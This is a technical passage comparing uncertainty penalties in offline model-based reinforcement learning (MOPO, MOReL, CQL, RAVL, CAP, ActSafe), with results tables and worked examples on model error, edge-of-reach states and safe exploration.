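Several of these algorithms are for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded experience. MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, trains an ensemble of networks that each predict a mean and a standard deviation for the next state. Its penalty is the largest standard deviation that any member predicts, which people would usually call an estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. The penalty doesn't use disagreement among the means. Yu and colleagues wanted to capture both kinds of uncertainty, and they acknowledge that their estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

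*MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses disagreement instead. It defines a state and action as "known" if the model is guaranteed to be accurate there. In practice, it checks whether the largest gap between any two ensemble members' predictions is below a threshold. If the agent takes an action that is unknown in its current state, the simulation moves it permanently to a state with a large negative reward. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives this cutoff as the main difference between MOReL and MOPO. MOPO's gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few uncertain steps and then return to familiar states.

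Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six penalties in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and recommended the standard deviation of the whole ensemble, which combines the predicted noise with the disagreement between the means. RAZER, a planner in *Mind the Uncertainty* (2023), separates the two, adding a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty and a bonus for epistemic uncertainty so that the agent explores where it lacks data. It accounts for both when checking for safety violations.

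We can compare these methods on two hypothetical actions, A and B, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0. The ten members of an ideal ensemble all agree about A, but nine predict that B never fails and one predicts that it always does.

| Method | For action A | For action B |
|---|---|---|
| MOPO: largest predicted noise | Penalty of 0.3 | No penalty |
| MOReL: largest disagreement | No penalty | Gap of 1, so B is probably unknown |
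| Lu and colleagues: standard deviation of the whole ensemble | Penalty of 0.3 | Penalty of 0.3 |
| RAZER: noise penalty and disagreement bonus | Penalty | Bonus |

Only MOReL behaves as ambiguity aversion requires. MOPO does the opposite, and the ensemble's standard deviation is the same for both actions because each has a total variance of 0.09. But Kidambi and colleagues justify MOReL by a performance guarantee, not by a preference for known odds.

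MOPO's simulations also lose the difference between A and B. MOPO picks a random ensemble member for every simulated step, so each step of B would fail with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and a simulated run of B would look exactly like a run of A. The engineer who treated two pumps from the same batch as independent made the same mistake. Using the same member for a whole run would preserve the difference.

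Descriptions of these methods often blur the distinction. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the uncertainty in "MOPO-style methods" as typically epistemic and measured by ensemble disagreement, but MOPO's formula doesn't compute ensemble disagreement. Some later methods change the formula. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), for example, adapts MOPO for real robots and penalizes epistemic uncertainty. Two systems described as versions of MOPO may therefore penalize different things.

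### Do the penalties track model error?

Lu and colleagues tested how well each penalty matched the model's actual errors. They trained policies without any penalty and selected the five that most exploited the model's errors. They then replayed these policies' steps from the model in the real simulator to measure each prediction's error. The robots were a half-cheetah, which runs on two legs, and a one-legged hopper.

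| Penalty | Rank correlation with error, half-cheetah | Rank correlation with error, hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Largest disagreement (as in MOReL) | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Largest predicted noise (as in MOPO) | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Variance of the members' log-likelihoods | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence of one member from the others | −0.02 | 0.22 |

Research on these offline methods had used only deterministic environments, where a correct estimate of the noise would be zero. In these simulators, an estimate labeled aleatoric must largely reflect the network's own mistakes, which raise its predicted noise as mentioned earlier. This helps explain why predicted noise does nearly as well as disagreement, and it supports reading the penalty as a margin for error. That reading may not carry over to environments with real randomness, where MOPO would also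 penalize noise that the model predicts correctly.

The guarantee also needs much more than these correlations, because a penalty can rank errors perfectly and still be far too small. Lu and colleagues searched for the best settings for each of 12 tasks. Among the tasks where the best penalty was the ensemble's standard deviation, its best weight ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. If this penalty measured the necessary margin on a fixed scale, that weight would probably vary much less.

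Yu and colleagues tried using the model's true prediction error as the penalty. They tested this on a half-cheetah running and then on one that had to jump, using only recordings of running. A third task was for a four-legged "ant" to run at an angle, using recordings of running straight ahead. These are the average total rewards:

| Penalty | Running | Jumping | Running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
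| Largest predicted noise | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not tested |
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |

The true error was best for running but not for jumping. This doesn't refute the margin reading, because the guarantee concerns how an error affects later rewards, and the error's size is only a rough guide to its effect. The penalty clearly mattered on the two tasks that required new behavior, but it didn't change the average for running. The jumping result without a penalty is also very unreliable, since its standard deviation across repetitions was 5,625 and a nearly identical method without a penalty averaged 2,971.

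### Staying near the data

MOPO's penalty allowed agents to learn some behavior that went beyond the data. The best recorded run would have received a reward of 1,809 on the jumping task, and MOPO's policy received more than twice that. There were limits to how far agents could go beyond the data, however, as the ant learned to run at 45 degrees but failed at 60 and 90.

Lu and colleagues tested this reading by using the penalties as detectors. The ensemble's standard deviation scored 0.90 at identifying the tenth of simulated steps with the largest errors (guessing scores 0.5), but only 0.79 at identifying the tenth farthest from the recorded data. The model was sometimes accurate far from the data, and the penalties could be low there too. Lu and colleagues suggest that this partly explains these methods' success, because the agent can learn from simulated experiences that are unfamiliar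 but correct.

Another popular algorithm, CQL, fits the "stay near the data" reading much better. It has no explicit estimate of uncertainty, but *Incorporating Explicit Uncertainty Estimates into Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that it acts as though its penalty were

*u*(*s*, *a*) = *π*(*a* | *s*) / *β*(*a* | *s*) − 1

where *π* is the probability that the new policy takes the action and *β* is the probability that the policy which collected the data took it. If the old policy chose an action one time in a thousand and the new one chooses it half the time, the penalty is 499. This is the same whether the data contain a thousand decisions in that state or a billion. In the larger data set, the action appears about a million times, so the agent could know its effects very well. The formula therefore measures departure from past behavior, which is a poor substitute for ignorance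 when there is plenty of data.

### Penalties with a perfect model

If the penalty's only purpose were to allow for model error, an agent with a perfect model wouldn't need one. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the real simulator, which reduced the uncertainty penalties to zero and left everything else unchanged. A score of 0 corresponds to random actions and 100 to an expert. A partly trained policy collected the data for the tasks below.

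| Task | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, perfect model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Scores fell by more than 80% on five of the nine tasks that Sims and colleagues tested. They call this a complete failure of existing methods, but the half-cheetah scored nearly as well as before on two of its three data sets. Even so, the result is hard to explain if the penalties work only by compensating for errors in the model.

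Their explanation concerns how the agent learns the *value* of a state, meaning the reward it can expect from there onwards. The agent updates its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next. To stop model errors from accumulating, designers simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. The agent can therefore reach some states only at the last step of a simulation. It uses its estimates for these "edge-of-reach" states to update other values, but never acts from them and so never corrects the estimates. It then favors actions that lead to the edge-of-reach states it overrates, and the error spreads to its estimates for other states.

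The evidence for this is good. In the robot tasks, the agent's value estimates grew enormously although the rewards it collected stayed below 10, so unrealistic simulated rewards can't have been the cause. In a simple test environment, correcting the values of edge-of-reach states solved the problem completely, although this changed the values of only 0.4% of the states the agent sampled. Sims and colleagues' method, RAVL, trains several value estimates and uses the lowest. It works with a perfect model because it doesn't depend on uncertainty about the world.

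Uncertainty penalties help with this problem by accident, because edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where the penalties are high. So on these benchmarks the penalty works largely as a regularizer. Kidambi and colleagues described a "regularizing effect" of their own method in 2020, but they meant that it discourages visits to unknown states. One could call the agent's poor knowledge of these states' values epistemic uncertainty, but longer simulations would reduce it, whereas more experience of the world might not. Lu and colleagues did find that much longer simulations with larger penalties usually improved results.

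Sims and colleagues acknowledge that learned models are unusually accurate on these benchmarks. They suggest combining their method with an uncertainty penalty where the model is less accurate, because ordinary model errors will matter more there.

Poor tuning can also make a penalty look less effective than it is. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) reports that MOPO often fails to match expert performance even when the data include an expert's decisions. In one of Yu and colleagues' own results, on a hopper data set that was half expert, copying the recorded actions scored 111.9 and MOPO scored 23.7. Lu and colleagues later raised MOPO's score to 105.8 with the same type of penalty, using a weight of about 39 instead of 1 and simulations of 43 steps instead of 5. Someone with only a fixed data set would find such settings much harder to identify.

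### Tuning the weight from experience

An agent that can act in the real world can adjust its penalty according to what happens. Ma and colleagues do this in an algorithm called CAP. After each run, it compares the real cost with the limit and changes the weight *κ*:

new *κ* = old *κ* + *α* × (real cost − limit)

where *α* sets the speed of adjustment and *κ* can't fall below zero. If the limit is 152 and a run costs 160, the weight rises by 8*α*. If the next run costs 140, it falls by 12*α*.

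Under this rule, only the relative sizes of the uncertainty estimate in different situations matter. If the estimate were half as large everywhere, the weight could settle at twice the value and the agent would behave the same way. CAP also uses different estimates for different problems, with MOPO's noise scale for robots that receive numerical readings and ensemble disagreement for a car that sees images. The penalty in CAP is therefore best understood as an adjustable margin.

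CAP also plans by simulating sequences of actions, without learning values in the way that causes the edge-of-reach problem, so its results are better evidence that a margin for model error can itself be useful. In a small grid world, CAP never exceeded the cost limit in 100 trials, while versions with a fixed weight did. Ma and colleagues see this as confirming their theory, but CAP set the weight using the adjustment rule, not the formula in their proof.

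On a half-cheetah with a speed limit, CAP exceeded the limit in fewer than 2 of its 100 training runs. Two methods that don't learn a model exceeded it in 108 and 203 of 1,000 runs. On the driving task, where the limit was that the car never skid, CAP broke this limit in about 93 of 200 runs.

The driving result shows that the adjustment rule can't prevent the first violation, because the weight rises only after a run has exceeded the limit. Bad luck can also raise the weight. If an agent takes action A 20 times and happens to fail six times, the weight rises even though the model was exactly right.

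### The avoidance loop

An agent that avoids uncertain states collects no data there, so it remains uncertain and continues to avoid them. Suppose an agent penalizes epistemic uncertainty and must choose between A and B 1,000 times. Both have an expected failure rate of 0.1, but the penalty raises B's score to 0.1 + 0.3*λ*, so the agent chooses A every time and expects 100 failures. It learns nothing about B from choosing A, so its choice never changes. If it instead started with B and switched to A only if B failed, it would expect about 10 failures in total.

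In Young's terms, the uncertainty about B is mechanism-reducible, because only data from a different source can remove it. Kidambi and colleagues reach a similar result for offline learning. With unlimited data of the same kind, most terms in their bound on lost reward shrink to zero, but the loss from unknown states that the best policy would visit can remain. An offline agent can't fill these gaps in its data, and if a company deploys the agent and trains its successor on the resulting records, the successor will inherit them.

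CAP's adjustable weight partly solves this problem. As long as real costs stay below the limit, the weight falls, and eventually the penalty no longer rules out B. But the weight can't fall below zero, where the agent is indifferent between the two actions, so the agent never has a positive reason to try B. RAZER's bonus for epistemic uncertainty gives it one, and a separate safety check is supposed to keep the bonus from leading the agent into danger.

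*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) combines optimism and pessimism in a similar way. Its algorithm plans optimistically where the agent is uncertain about the world's dynamics, which encourages exploration, but is pessimistic about whether a plan satisfies the safety constraints. Under certain regularity assumptions about the constraints and dynamics, the agent provably stays safe while it learns and finds a nearly optimal policy in finite time. The paper also reports state-of-the-art results on difficult exploration tasks in standard safety benchmarks.

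The same ignorance therefore counts in favor of a plan when an agent looks for something to learn and against it when the agent checks for safety. Suppose an agent has 20 steps and two actions. A fails 10% of the time, and the agent believes B has a 90% chance of never failing and a 10% chance of always failing. An optimistic agent would try B because it might never fail. But if the agent checks safety pessimistically, it assumes that B always fails, so trying B once and then using A for the remaining 19 steps would lead to 1 + 1.9 = 2.9 expected failures. If the limit is 3, the agent can try B and will probably discover that it never fails. If the limit is 2.5, the agent has to use A throughout, even though it believes that trying B, and switching to A only if B fails, would lead to just 0.29 expected failures.

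Optimism can break the loop only if the agent can tolerate the worst plausible result of an experiment or can learn about the risky option from safer ones. A robot, for example, can learn about high speeds by gradually going faster, because its behavior at one speed is evidence of how it will behave at slightly higher speeds. In Young's two-region example, region 2 provides no evidence about region 1, so an agent that must not enter region 1 until it has evidence of safety will never enter it.
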